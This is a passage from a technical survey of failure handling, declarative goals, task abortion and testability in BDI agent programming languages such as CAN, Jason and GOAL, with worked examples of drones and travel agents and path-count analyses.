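They consider the effect minor as long as this probability is low compared with that of action failure. Failure handling remains worthwhile, since without it the rates in the middle column would be 33%, 76% and 99%. But the effect matters for a safety argument, because a 1% chance of having no applicable plan more than triples the failure rate. If actions fail only 1% of the time, the same chance raises the rate from 0.006% to 1.1%. Retrying cannot help an agent that has no applicable plan to begin with, so the top goal fails at least as often as the agent starts without one.

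The model also keeps this probability constant however many plans the agent has used up. In practice it probably rises, because fewer plans remain and the failed plans may have changed the situation.

### What a failed plan leaves behind

In the depth-2 tree, the first plan for the top goal fails in 18.6% of runs, even though the agent can recover from failures lower in the tree. The plan fails at its first action in 5% of runs. In the other 13.6%, the agent has already completed at least one action before it tries a backup plan.

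The interpreter does not undo those actions. A planning program can abandon a line of search and leave nothing to undo, because it was only considering the steps, whereas a BDI agent has already carried them out.

Suppose the conference agent does believe that its car works, but selects the flight plan first. It books a ticket and goes to the airport, where the airline cancels the flight. The agent has no other plan for getting on board, so the flight plan fails and it turns to the car plan. The context condition still holds, since the agent owns a car and the venue is within driving distance. But the car is at home, so the attempt to start it fails and the trip fails too, although the agent could have gone home and driven. The outcome is worse if the platform doesn't report the failure, because the agent then records that the engine is on and that it has driven to the venue, and counts the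 trip as a success. In either case it still has a ticket that neither plan would cancel.

The programmer could add "at home" to the car plan's context condition. That fixes this case, but an agent with three plans for a goal may try any one of them after none, one or both of the others have failed, and each failure may have happened at any step. Few programmers will think through all of these starting points.

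Bordini and Hübner intend Jason's failure plans partly to reverse the effects of earlier actions before the agent tries again, as the go-home agent does when it walks back to the office, where it left its bicycle. Someone still has to write the reversal, and some actions can't be reversed, such as a drone dropping its cargo into the sea.

### Trying for ever

Another problem is that the go-home agent's failure plan posts the goal again with no record that the train plan has failed. If the agent still believes that a train is imminent, it may select that plan again, and it could keep walking between the office and the station. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that retrying without a record of tried plans allows infinitely many different runs, because the same plan can fail any number of times.

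CAN avoids this by removing each plan from the set when the agent selects it, so three plans give at most three attempts. Declarative goals are an exception because they are designed to retry. But removing plans also means the agent cannot retry one that failed for a temporary reason. An engine that was too cold to start at seven may start at nine, but by then the agent has discarded the car plan. Archibald and colleagues want to extend the language so that agents can select failed plans again. This would make agents more persistent but require another limit on retrying.

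### Two versions of one rule

The recovery rule has two published versions. The older one belongs to CANPLAN, a 2006 extension of CAN that adds planning.

| Version | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older | P₁ has not finished and cannot step | P₁ ▷ P₂ becomes P₂ |
| Newer | P₁ has not finished and cannot step, and P₂ can step to P₂′ | P₁ ▷ P₂ becomes P₂′ |

Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, made the change deliberately. Under the older rule, an agent may give up its current plan and then find that it has no better one. They wanted agents to commit to their plans, but within reason. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for soda and finds it sold out. The agent should buy a bottle of water rather than give up on having a drink or wait indefinitely for a delivery. If the shop had nothing else to drink, waiting for the soda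 might make sense.

The two versions behave differently when the agent's beliefs change at the right moment. Suppose the conference agent's car won't start and no flight has seats, but the agent is also contacting the garage and the airline as part of another intention. Before good news arrives, the older rule makes the agent discard the car plan and move to the backup at once, while the newer rule prevents it from moving because the flight plan is not applicable.

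| Rule | A seat becomes available | The garage repairs the car |
|---|---|---|
| Older | the agent flies | the trip fails, because the car plan has gone |
| Newer, if the agent keeps blocked intentions | the agent flies | the agent drives |
| Newer, if the agent removes blocked intentions at once | too late, the agent has dropped the trip | too late, the agent has dropped the trip |

The first row assumes that the news arrives before the agent gives up on the backup as well.

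The last two rows show why published accounts of the change seem to contradict each other. Sardina and Padgham present the newer rule as a way for the agent to wait. Archibald and colleagues, whose model uses the newer rule, say that the older rule leaves time for beliefs to change and the newer one leaves none. Their version of CAN lets the agent remove any intention that cannot take a step, so an agent that tries to wait may lose the task.

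Archibald and colleagues think it is unclear which version is better in practice, and the answer probably depends on the job. The conference agent loses little by waiting, but a drone that hovers until its first plan becomes possible again drains its battery. A developer who relies on a proof about recovery needs to know which version the proof assumes and how the platform handles blocked intentions.

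### A drone with contingency plans

Archibald and colleagues also modelled a drone that retrieves an object and has to cope with malfunctions. It has five plans for the job:

```
e_retrv : no_malfunction  ←  take_off ; goal(at_destination, path_1, malfunction) ; retrieve
e_retrv : no_malfunction  ←  take_off ; goal(at_destination, path_2, malfunction) ; retrieve
e_retrv : no_malfunction  ←  take_off ; goal(at_destination, path_3, malfunction) ; retrieve
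e_retrv : sensor_malfunction  ←  return_to_base
e_retrv : engine_malfunction  ←  activate_parking ; send_GPS
```

If the engine malfunctions on the first path, the goal's failure condition becomes true, so the goal fails and the plan fails with it. The other two routes don't apply during a malfunction, but the last plan does, so the drone goes into parking mode and sends its position. This design allows for partial effects, because the two contingency plans make sense for a drone already in the air.

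The researchers found that in a transition system of 644 states, the agent successfully completes its intention on every run before removing it. But completing any one of the five plans counts as success, even if the drone only parks in a field and sends its coordinates. The result therefore does not mean that the drone always brings back the object.

The result also does not establish whether the drone picks the right contingency plan. If the engine and the sensors both malfunction, the last two plans are both applicable, and the rules allow either. The drone may then try to fly home on a faulty engine, unless the precondition of "return to base" rules this out. In the model, only the agent's actions change the environment, so a malfunction can arise only as an effect of something the drone does, not at an arbitrary moment.

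The three routes are also less useful as backups for one another than they appear. The declarative goal makes the drone retry the same path until it arrives or something malfunctions, so a blocked path never causes it to switch to another. The drone tries a second route only if "take off" or "retrieve" cannot execute. If "retrieve" is the action that fails, the drone has already flown to the destination, and its new plan begins with taking off.

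### Finished or failed?

CAN distinguishes success from failure within an intention. The recovery rule applies only if P₁ has not finished, so an agent that has completed a plan doesn't run the backups. CAN doesn't make this distinction at the top of the intention, where a single rule removes both finished and failed intentions.

Archibald and colleagues had to split this rule into separate success and failure cases in their model before they could check the drone's property. The agent itself doesn't record which case occurred. An operator who sees that the drone has no intentions left can't tell whether it completed the job or ran out of plans, and the agent has no record of failure to trigger a further response, such as calling for help. For the retrieval drone, the operator would also need to know which plan succeeded.

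### Stopping a task on purpose

Sometimes an agent must stop a task that is going well, perhaps because an operator has cancelled it. Jason has several commands for this, and Bordini and Hübner define their effects.

| Command | Effect on a task that contains the goal |
|---|---|
| .drop_desire | the agent removes the whole intention and posts no failure event |
| .fail_goal | the agent treats the goal as failed and runs the failure plan, if there is one |
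| .succeed_goal | the agent treats the goal as achieved and goes on to the next step |

The first command can remove more than a programmer expects. If the conference agent drops the sub-goal of getting on board, it abandons the entire trip, and because there is no failure event, no plan runs to cancel the ticket. The third command relies on the programmer to judge correctly that the goal has been achieved. If the agent uses it before boarding, it will try to go on to the venue without having taken the flight.

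Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues developed formal rules for ending tasks in a more orderly way, beginning with *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (2007). *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) distinguishes dropping a goal, which means ending it without any clean-up, from aborting it, which means following a plan for ending it. Harland and colleagues treat a drop as an abort whose clean-up has no steps, so the same mechanism covers both.

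The robot in the kitchen-robot paper instead computes the clean-up when the command arrives, using the current state, the desired state and the actions it can take. This suits a command that may come at any moment, because no programmer could write a plan for every half-finished dish. But it makes assurance harder, because nobody can review the steps before deployment and developers have to trust the robot's model of its own actions.

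Harland and colleagues also cover suspending and resuming tasks. CAN has no way to mark an intention as suspended, so even if the agent leaves an intention alone, the rules allow it to continue at any time. Archibald and colleagues see the work by Harland and colleagues as a good basis for labelling each intention as active or suspended, so that a developer could state properties about a particular task. An agent that resumes a task after an hour also needs to check the plan's context condition again.

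Long-running actions complicate failure handling. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), most BDI languages either halt the whole agent until an action ends or leave the programmer to track its progress. Jason suspends only the intention that requested the action. But if the agent then drops that intention, the formal rule only deletes the action from the list of those awaiting a result, and does not stop a motor that is already running.

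Dennis and Fisher extended the rules of Harland and colleagues to deal with this. Their version gives each action explicit conditions for success, failure and aborting, suspends the goal while the action runs, and has the agent monitor those conditions. A drone could then break off a flight when the weather worsens, instead of discovering at the end of the leg that it should have turned back. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* reported no known formal implementation that monitored individual actions for failure in this way.

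## What can go wrong when goals are conditions and plans are steps?

An agent can complete every step of a plan without getting the result it wanted. Failure handling doesn't start in this case, because no step has failed. An agent with only procedural goals won't notice the problem, because it has no stated result to check against its beliefs.

In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat. The cat knows there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair, then onto the table. If someone moves the chair, the cat should look for another route, perhaps via a shelf. If it finds food on the shelf, it should stop and eat. If someone moves the food instead of the chair, the cat will reach an empty table even if it carries out its plan perfectly. To behave sensibly in the last two cases, the cat needs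 a stated condition, "be where there is food", as well as a list of steps.

A condition alone is not enough either. The agent has to work out its steps from scratch, which is slow when the surroundings keep changing, and it might adopt goals it cannot achieve, such as stopping the rain. Winikoff and colleagues therefore combined the condition and the steps in one construct, and designed CAN around it. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues relied more on conditions. They distinguish "goals-to-be" from "goals-to-do", and their language GOAL has no plan library. A GOAL agent stores its beliefs and goals-to-be, and chooses one action at a time using rules that refer to both.

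### What the agent does in each case

CAN writes a declarative goal as goal(φₛ, P, φ_f). When the agent starts pursuing the goal, it copies P, so the goal becomes goal(φₛ, P ▷ P, φ_f). The agent executes the left copy and keeps the right one in reserve. Its next step depends on its beliefs and on how far it has got.

| The agent believes | State of the left copy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
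| φₛ | any | counts the goal as achieved and discards the rest of P |
| φ_f | any | counts the goal as failed and turns to a backup plan, if it has one |
| neither | can take a step | takes the step |
| neither | finished | starts P again from the beginning |
| neither | stuck | starts P again from the beginning |

A declarative goal therefore ends only when the agent believes φₛ or φ_f, not when P completes or fails. AgentSpeak has no such construct, but Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge showed in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* how to build various types of declarative goal from patterns of ordinary plans.

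The table does not cover an agent that believes φₛ and φ_f at once. Winikoff and colleagues assume that the two conditions exclude each other, and Archibald and colleagues call this the usual assumption in practice. But in Archibald and colleagues' own retrieval drone example, φₛ is "at destination" and φ_f is "malfunction", so both hold if the engine fails just as the drone arrives. The rules then allow the drone either to park or to count the flight as a success and go on to pick up the object with a faulty engine. Changing φₛ to "at destination and no malfunction" would remove the ambiguity.

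### Steps that miss the condition

CAN does not check that P can bring about φₛ. A programmer could write goal(at_home, water_plants, house_sold), and the agent would keep watering the plants until it believed it was at home or that the house had been sold. Sardina and Padgham require the agent to have a relevant plan before it adopts a goal, but a plan is relevant if its trigger matches, regardless of what its steps do.

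Real mismatches between a plan and its goal are less obvious. Suppose an agent has the goal goal(room_warm, switch_on_heater, power_cut), and someone has set the heater's thermostat to 12 degrees. The agent switches the heater on successfully, but the room stays cold. With a procedural goal, the agent would move on to its next task as though the room were warm. With the declarative goal, it doesn't move on, which is safer if the next task needs a warm room, but it switches the heater on again and again.

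### Retrying for ever

Each restart repeats the plan's side effects. Suppose the conference agent has the goal

goal(at_venue, book_flight ; get_on_board ; go_to_venue, conference_cancelled)

and the airline keeps cancelling its flights. The agent books a ticket, fails to get on board, starts again and books another ticket. In Archibald and colleagues' program "book flight" has no precondition, so the agent can go on buying tickets until the conference is called off.

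The failure condition guards against this only if the agent can come to believe it. "The goal is impossible" is a natural choice for φ_f, but it works poorly unless some sensor or action can add that belief. "The deadline has passed" or "three tickets bought" is cruder but works, because a clock or a counter can establish it. With conditions like these, the programmer has to decide in advance how much the agent should try before giving up.

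Sardina and Padgham changed the restart rule to make agents less persistent. Under the new rule, a goal becomes blocked if the agent has no applicable plan for it after a restart, and the agent can then try a backup plan for the larger goal that the blocked one served. They acknowledge that an agent will still persist indefinitely if it always has an executable plan that never achieves the goal, because the rule assumes that a plan has a good chance of achieving the goal when its context condition holds.

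It is easy to fall into this gap. The retrieval drone's plan for its first route is

e_path1 : true ← navigate_path_1

Suppose the first route is closed and the action cannot execute. Because the context condition is "true", the drone can always select the plan again, find the action impossible and restart. If the programmer had written "path 1 is open" instead, the goal would become blocked and the drone would try its second route. Under the rules that Archibald and colleagues modelled, the drone would keep trying the first route in both cases.

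### Success on a false belief

GOAL's default policy is blind commitment, under which an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. Sardina and Padgham describe two policies that let agents drop goals more readily. A single-minded agent also drops a goal that it believes is impossible, and an open-minded agent also drops one when the reason for it has gone. All three policies depend on the agent's beliefs. If a faulty position reading makes the retrieval drone believe it has arrived, it drops the goal of getting there and tries to pick up an object that isn't there. Correcting the reading a minute later does not restore the goal.

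An outdated belief has the same effect. In the conference program, two actions add the belief "at venue" and none removes it. This is harmless when the program arranges only one trip. But if a programmer reused the program for a second conference, with "at venue" as the success condition, the goal would succeed before the agent took any steps. In the GOAL language, the agent could not adopt the goal at all, because GOAL agents cannot adopt goals they already believe achieved.

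Failing to notice a success can be just as harmful. De Boer and colleagues' example program is a shopping agent that buys books online. It can pay for its cart whenever it believes a book is in the cart and still has the goal of having bought it. If a payment went through without the agent updating its beliefs, it could pay twice.

### Stopping too early

Once an agent believes φₛ, it discards the rest of the plan, as the cat does when it finds food on the shelf. This is a problem if the rest of the plan was there to tidy up. Take an agent that fills a tank:

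goal(tank_full, open_valve ; wait_until_full ; close_valve, leak)

1. The agent opens the valve.
2. It waits until the tank is full, and adds the belief "tank full".
3. It now believes φₛ, so it counts the goal as achieved and discards "close valve".

The tank overflows, although every step worked and every belief was true.

The programmer can move the last step outside the goal:

goal(tank_full, open_valve ; wait_until_full, leak) ; close_valve

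The agent now closes the valve when the tank is full. But if there is a leak, the goal fails, the sequence stops, and the valve stays open during the leak. Making the success condition "tank full and valve closed" has the same weakness, since a leak still interrupts the plan before its last step. With either repair, the agent also needs a backup plan that closes the valve if there is a leak.

This hazard is more regular in languages that follow the theory of rational agents more closely. Sardina and Padgham proved that if an agent in their language starts without any goal that it believes achieved or failed, it never ends a cycle with one. Earlier versions of CAN did not guarantee this, so an agent might keep pursuing a goal it had already achieved. The guarantee prevents this waste, but it also means that the agent abandons the remaining steps at the first opportunity. The interpreter of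 Bordini and colleagues likewise checks goal conditions in every cycle, starting at the bottom of each intention. When a goal succeeds, the agent discards all the plans stacked above it, including any steps that would have released a resource.

### What the condition leaves out

The shopping agent's goal is to have bought two particular books. Any purchase of the two books satisfies it, whatever the price, edition or delivery date. A programmer who writes out the steps has considered at least one acceptable way of doing the job, but one who writes a condition accepts every way of reaching it that the plan library allows, now or after someone extends it.

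The success condition φₛ cannot capture some constraints, because the agent tests it against its current beliefs. For example, φₛ can require that the drone be at its destination, but not that it got there without flying over the airfield, unless some belief records the route. Putting "over airfield" into the failure condition φ_f doesn't prevent the violation, because the goal fails only once the drone is already there. To keep the drone away, the programmer has to build the constraint into the plans or the preconditions of the actions.

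Dividing a condition into separate goals also changes its meaning. De Boer and colleagues point out that an agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies without wanting to be in both places at once. Similarly, an agent with the separate goals "pump off" and "hatch closed" may switch the pump off, drop that goal, and then turn the pump on again while closing the hatch. It then has no goals left, but the pump is running. If the programmer joins them into one goal, "pump off and hatch closed", the agent isn't finished until it believes both are true at the same time.

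### A drone that never stops patrolling

Endless retrying is sometimes what the designer wants. Archibald and colleagues' patrol drone depends on it:

```
e_init   : true           ←  goal(false, e_task, false)
e_task   : true           ←  goal(harsh_weather ∨ battery_low, e_patrol, false) ; e_pause
e_patrol : true           ←  patrol
e_pause  : battery_low    ←  request ; wait ; charge
e_pause  : harsh_weather  ←  activate_parking
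```

The outer goal has "false" as both its success condition and its failure condition. The agent can never believe "false", so the goal never ends. The inner goal's success condition is, unusually, a reason to stop flying.

1. The drone starts e_task and patrols repeatedly.
2. The battery runs low. The inner goal counts as achieved, and the drone moves on to e_pause, where it requests a charge, waits and charges.
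3. This completes e_task. Since the agent believes neither of the outer goal's conditions, it starts e_task again.

The researchers checked the property A[G F p], which holds across the program's 239 states and 287 transitions. The proposition p is true in any state where the outer goal is under way, whether the drone is flying or parked. Suppose that no action or sensor removes the belief "harsh weather" after a storm. Each time the agent restarts e_task, the inner goal succeeds at once and the drone parks again. The drone never patrols again, yet A[G F p] is still true. To show that the drone always resumes patrolling, a developer would have to check a formula about the action "patrol" itself and assume that the weather clears and that the agent notices.

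The outer goal also prevents any other plan from taking over. If no charger is available and "charge" cannot execute, the pause plan fails. The agent restarts e_task, finds the battery still low, and requests a charge again. It repeats this until the battery is empty, because no belief can make the outer goal fail and trigger an emergency landing.

Persistence suits patrolling because the job has no final state and each round uses little more than a battery charge. Sardina and Padgham consider this level of commitment appropriate for top-level goals, but not always for a sub-goal that exists only to serve something else. It also suits an agent trying to attend a conference less well, since each new attempt requires another ticket and the goal is worthless after a certain date. A developer would want to prove that this agent eventually stops trying, which is nearly the opposite property.

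Even a patrol drone needs a way to stop. If an operator sends a separate event telling it to return to base, the agent forms a second intention and may interleave flying home with patrolling. A safer design uses goal(false, e_task, recalled) and a second plan for e_init that flies the drone home. The recall makes the patrol goal fail, and the agent then switches to the second plan.

### Reactions that serve no stated goal

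In most BDI languages, a change of belief can trigger a plan directly. Bordini and colleagues give the examples of an agent that makes tea when it becomes thirsty and a robot that goes to its charging station when its battery is low. Only the designer knows the purpose of such a plan, which might be to keep the battery above some level. The intention has no success condition, so the agent can't tell whether the reaction worked or still needs to be finished.

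A belief triggers a reaction when the agent adds it, not for as long as it holds. A robot with a low battery that docks at a dead charger completes its plan successfully. The battery is still low, but the robot's belief that it is low hasn't changed, so there is no new event and the robot does nothing more about it.

Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan in the library should serve a goal and that reactions should sit inside those plans. *AgentSpeak(ER)* (Ricci, Bordini and colleagues, 2018) presented an earlier form of the idea. Under this design, an agent reacts to an event only while it is pursuing a goal for which the programmer wrote a reaction. This gives each reaction a purpose, but an idle agent has no reactions. A low-battery reaction would have to go inside a goal that is always active, like the patrol drone's outer goal. If a programmer moved it into a cleaning goal, the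 robot would react to a low battery only while cleaning.

The researchers tested the proposal by extending two platforms, Jason and ASTRA. One agent announced a task to eleven others, collected their bids for up to four seconds and awarded a contract. They increased the number of these auctions running at once. In Jason, the time needed grew in proportion to the number of auctions. Both extended platforms were faster than the ordinary versions, though the researchers caution that the speedup in Jason may be specific to this application.

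The experiments measured speed rather than faults, but the ordinary Jason program shows one fault that the new structure avoids. Its reactions to incoming bids could trigger the award more than once, so the programmer had to add a check that no other award was in progress. In the extended version, awarding the contract is the step after collecting bids. The ASTRA version also gives plans inside a goal precedence over plans outside it. If a programmer specifies within a goal how the agent handles a payment, a plan added outside that goal can't replace it.

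The example uses stated conditions less than one might expect. The goal of collecting bids has "false" as its success condition, which is never met, so a special action ends the goal when all the answers have arrived or the time is up. The reactions now belong to a named goal, but the agent still relies on a step to mark that goal as finished.

### Generating the steps from the condition

Another way to prevent a mismatch is to compute the steps from the goal. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) does this with a tool called ATLantis. ATL describes what groups of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the other agents do. ATL can also express constraints on how a goal is reached. For example, ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩(¬over_airfield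 U at_destination) means that the drone can reach its destination without flying over the airfield on the way.

The developer supplies the goals as ATL formulas and a model of the agents, their actions and the effects of those actions. For every combination of what one agent might know and not know, ATLantis uses a model checker to look for a strategy. It turns each strategy into an AgentSpeak plan whose context condition describes that state of knowledge. No two context conditions overlap, so the agent never has to choose between plans.

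Léveillé tried the tool on a small game in which two agents must meet at a treasure and mine it together. The grid has four rows and three columns, and an agent may be unsure of its own position and of the other agent's. For a row, the agent's knowledge can be any non-empty set of the four possibilities, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases, and for a column it gives 2³ − 1 = 7. With two agents to locate, the number of plans is

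(15 × 7)² = 11,025

The tool generated the plans in just under five minutes. But on a grid with twice as many rows and columns, the same calculation gives (255 × 63)², or about 258 million plans. Generating them would take around 80 days, even if each strategy took no longer to find. Léveillé has not tested the tool on anything larger than the original game.

A small mistake in the model can produce plans that do the wrong thing. The model must also be deterministic, so it cannot represent an action that sometimes fails. The tool allows for uncertainty in only one agent and assumes that all the others know everything.

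Even with a correct model, the guarantee is weaker than it appears. Léveillé counts a goal as attainable if the agent has a strategy from each state it might be in, even when those strategies require different actions and the agent can't tell which state it is in. The agent may therefore pick an action that is right for one possible state when it is actually in another. When the model checker finds no strategy for a state of uncertainty, ATLantis looks for one that it computed earlier for specific values within the uncertain range. The resulting plan works if those are the actual values.

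At runtime, the agent also drops its current plan and selects a new one when its beliefs change, so it often executes only the first step of each plan. In the demonstration, one agent's new plan began with a move into the edge of the grid, which left it where it was. The plan was valid because it would still have reached the treasure eventually. Both agents eventually succeeded, but there is no general guarantee that an agent will make progress by executing the first steps of successive plans. Each generated plan also begins with a Jason command that drops all the agent's intentions, so an agent that was also monitoring its battery would stop doing so.

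## Can testing give enough assurance?

Both agents in Léveillé's game reached the treasure in one run, but another run might have gone differently. Every test has this limitation, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when a set of tests is large enough to rely on. Software engineers call this rule a test adequacy criterion.

The "all paths" criterion requires a test for every route through the program from start to finish. The "all edges" criterion, better known as branch coverage, only requires that every outcome of each choice occurs in at least one test. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2²⁰ paths, just over a million. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one where every choice is yes and one where every choice is no.

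Winikoff and Cranefield measured how hard BDI programs are to test using the all-paths criterion, which requires testing every path through a program. Many engineers consider this criterion impractical, mainly because a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Most of the goal-plan trees they studied have no loops, so they could calculate the exact number of paths.

### Counting the paths

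The calculation uses the same regular goal-plan trees as the failure probabilities, now with j plans per goal, k sub-goals per higher plan, and ℓ actions in place of each single action. S is the number of ways to succeed, and F is the number of ways to fail. With failure handling, the counts are as follows.

| Part of the tree | Ways to succeed | Ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | S = 1 | F = ℓ |
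| Goal | S_goal = Σ j!/(j−i)! · F_plan^(i−1) · S_plan, for i from 1 to j | F_goal = j! · F_plan^j |
| Higher plan | S_plan = S_goal^k | F_plan = ℓ + (F_goal + ℓ·S_goal)(1 + S_goal + … + S_goal^(k−1)) |

In the sum for a goal, the i-th attempt is the one that succeeds, after i−1 plans have failed. The agent can pick i plans out of j in j!/(j−i)! different orders. The goal fails only if all j plans fail. A higher-level plan can fail at any action or sub-goal, once everything before it has succeeded.

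The smallest interesting case is a goal with two plans, one consisting of action a and the other of action b. It has 2 + 2 = 4 ways to succeed and 2 ways to fail:

```
succeeds:   a        b        a fails, b        b fails, a
fails:      a fails, b fails           b fails, a fails
```

The go-home agent has three plans, of four, one and four steps. Assuming that any step can fail and that the agent can try the plans in any order, failure handling increases the number of paths from 12 to 165.

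The numbers grow quickly in deeper trees. The calculation below works from the bottom up for a tree with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and ℓ = 1.

| Part of the tree | Succeed, without failure handling | Fail, without failure handling | Succeed, with failure handling | Fail, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal at depth 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
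| Plan above it | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Goal at depth 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan above it | 64 | 307 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Goal at depth 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

This is a small program, with 21 goals and 62 actions. Running every path once would take almost 800 years at a thousand tests a second. Failure handling creates so many paths because a failure no longer ends the run. It can be followed by any possible run of the remaining plans, and this repeats at each level of the tree.

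To check that real interpreters behave as these formulas predict, Winikoff and Cranefield programmed two small trees in JACK, a commercial BDI platform, and made JACK run through every combination of choices and failures. It produced exactly the predicted paths, 6 for the smaller tree and 162 for the slightly larger one.

### A real program, and ordinary programs

Real goal-plan trees are less regular. Winikoff and Cranefield took one from a published account of a system that Daimler built to manage business processes. They could not run the system, so they counted paths from the diagram, which contains 57 goals. If each plan is a single action, failure handling raises the number of successful paths from 294,912 to about 9.66 × 10¹¹. With four actions per plan, the number is about 2.98 × 10²⁰.

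The Daimler tree is simpler than most BDI programs because it offers a choice of plans only at the bottom. Even so, its developers reported that it was a big challenge to find context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten of their test scenarios.

To check whether BDI programs have unusually many paths for their size, Winikoff and Cranefield counted paths in procedural programs made only of statements, sequences and if-then choices. Such a program with m statements has at most 3^(m/3) paths, and the maximum is slightly lower than this when m is not a multiple of three. For 62 statements the maximum is 6,973,568,802. The BDI tree with 62 actions has about 900 times as many successful paths.

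Procedural programs are usually easier to test than their maximum number of paths suggests. A program with seven statements can have up to 12 paths, but the average over all such programs is 4.4. Extrapolating this average to 62 statements gives only a few thousand paths, which a developer could test. On this criterion, BDI programs are much harder to test than procedural programs of the same size.

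### Branch coverage changes the picture

Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, repeated the analysis with branch coverage. This takes far fewer tests because one test can cover branches in several parts of a program. Suppose a plan has two sub-goals in sequence, each with the six paths of the smallest tree, of which four succeed and two fail. Covering all paths takes 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 tests, because the plan stops if the first sub-goal fails, and each of its four successes must be combined with each of the second sub-goal's six paths. For branch coverage, 2 + 6 = 8 tests are enough, because the six tests of the second sub-goal can include all four successes of the first.

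Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, revised the figures and made the comparison fairer by including exception handlers, which procedural programs use to recover from errors and which earlier comparisons had left out. Field studies had found that between 0.25% and 1% of statements in object-oriented programs were exception handlers, so he allowed 1%, rounded up. The procedural figures below are the most tests that any program of that size could need.

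| Plans per goal | Sub-goals per plan | Depth | Actions or statements | BDI program | Procedural, no handlers | Procedural, 1% handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

Automated testing could run all the tests that any of the BDI programs needs. The tree with 2.5 × 10¹³ paths needs only 141 tests, hardly more than a procedural program with one exception handler. In the third case, the procedural program may need over four times as many tests as the BDI program. BDI programs are clearly harder to test only in the two cases with three plans per goal. A procedural program made of deeply nested exception handlers would be harder to test than any of the BDI programs, with up to 1,892 tests for 62 statements, but nobody writes programs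 like that.

Failure handling also matters much less under this criterion. Winikoff found that disabling it did not significantly reduce the number of tests.

### Why an agent's history matters

Software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. A particular reason to require more when testing agents is that failed plans leave their effects behind, so a backup plan that works after one failure may not work after another.

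The go-home agent illustrates this. Suppose a tester runs these two cases:

1. The agent cannot leave the office on foot, so the train plan fails at its first step. The agent cycles home.
2. The agent walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, so the train plan fails at its second step. The agent takes the bus.

Together, these tests cover failure at the first step, failure at the second step, switching to the bicycle and switching to the bus. But none of them covers the agent failing at the station and then choosing the bicycle, which is still at the office. Branch coverage doesn't require testing that combination, though all-paths coverage does.

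For a program this small, a middle course is to test every first failure followed by every possible next plan. The three plans have nine steps at which the agent can fail, with two other plans to try after each, so this would take 18 tests. They would find the missing-bicycle fault, but not a fault that appears only after two plans have failed.

Testing every path can still miss faults, because a path includes the steps the agent took but not the values it was working with. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a program whose only statement squares a number. It has one path, which a single test covers with any number. Similarly, one successful bicycle trip covers the cycling path but doesn't show what happens when the rain sensor is broken.

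### How far to trust the counts

The path counts rest on several simplifications, of which some make the counts too high and others too low. The regular trees have no concurrency, so the counts omit the interleavings that arise when an agent pursues several goals at once. The trees also exclude plans that post their own goal again. Winikoff and Cranefield separately examined a tree with such a plan. Its goal has two plans, of which one is a single action and the other is an action followed by the same goal. Even with runs limited to 62 actions, this tree has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths.

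However, the calculation assumes that the agent can choose any untried plan at any time. In a real program, context conditions rule out many of these choices. If one plan requires "raining" and another requires "not raining", the agent can try one after the other only if the weather changes in between. The true number of paths may therefore be much lower than the formula gives, and finding out how much lower requires examining the particular program.

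The counts also give every path equal weight, although some are far more likely than others. If each action in the 62-action tree fails 5% of the time, about half of all runs contain no failure, and these runs follow 128 of the 2.5 × 10¹³ paths. A modest set of tests can therefore cover most of what the agent will do in practice. Larger trees, however, have too many paths to test even without the unlikely ones. A tree with three plans per goal, three sub-goals per plan and depth 3 still has about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths on which at most a tenth of the actions fail.

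Rare paths are often the ones that matter for safety. At the same 5% rate, the top goal of the 62-action tree fails in about 3% of runs, but these runs are spread over three quarters of the paths, so random testing will seldom reach any particular one of those paths.

Testing the parts separately only partly solves the problem, because it is hard to reproduce every situation in which the agent may pursue a sub-goal. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system cannot establish that it is correct, and compare this limit with that of certifying a pilot or a surgeon. An examination cannot show how a person will act in every situation, so airlines also provide a co-pilot. Their argument is strongest for programs in which mistakes have serious consequences and plans leave lasting effects. For an agent whose actions are easy to undo, good branch coverage may well be enough.

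### Where the bugs are

If developers cannot test everything, they need to know what to check. *On the Validation of Belief–Desire–Intention Agents* (Sudeikat, Braubach and colleagues, 2006) identifies three things: whether the agent's beliefs are consistent, whether it adopts the right goals, and whether it executes its plans correctly. Its method lets programmers attach assertions, which are conditions they expect always to hold, to beliefs, goals and plans. The platform reports any violation when the agent's state changes. In the paper's example of robots mining ore on Mars, one robot has an assertion that it never stores more ore locations than exist.

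Developers can find some faults without running the agent. Sudeikat and colleagues' tools check for internal events that trigger no plan and messages that no agent can receive. In the Mars example, one mistake in declaring a message leaves the robot that confirms ore sites unable to contact the robot that mines them.

In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) classify faults by comparing a log of the agent's behaviour with its requirements. Each requirement has the form "given a precondition, when a trigger occurs, then the agent does something".

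| Result | What the log contains | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
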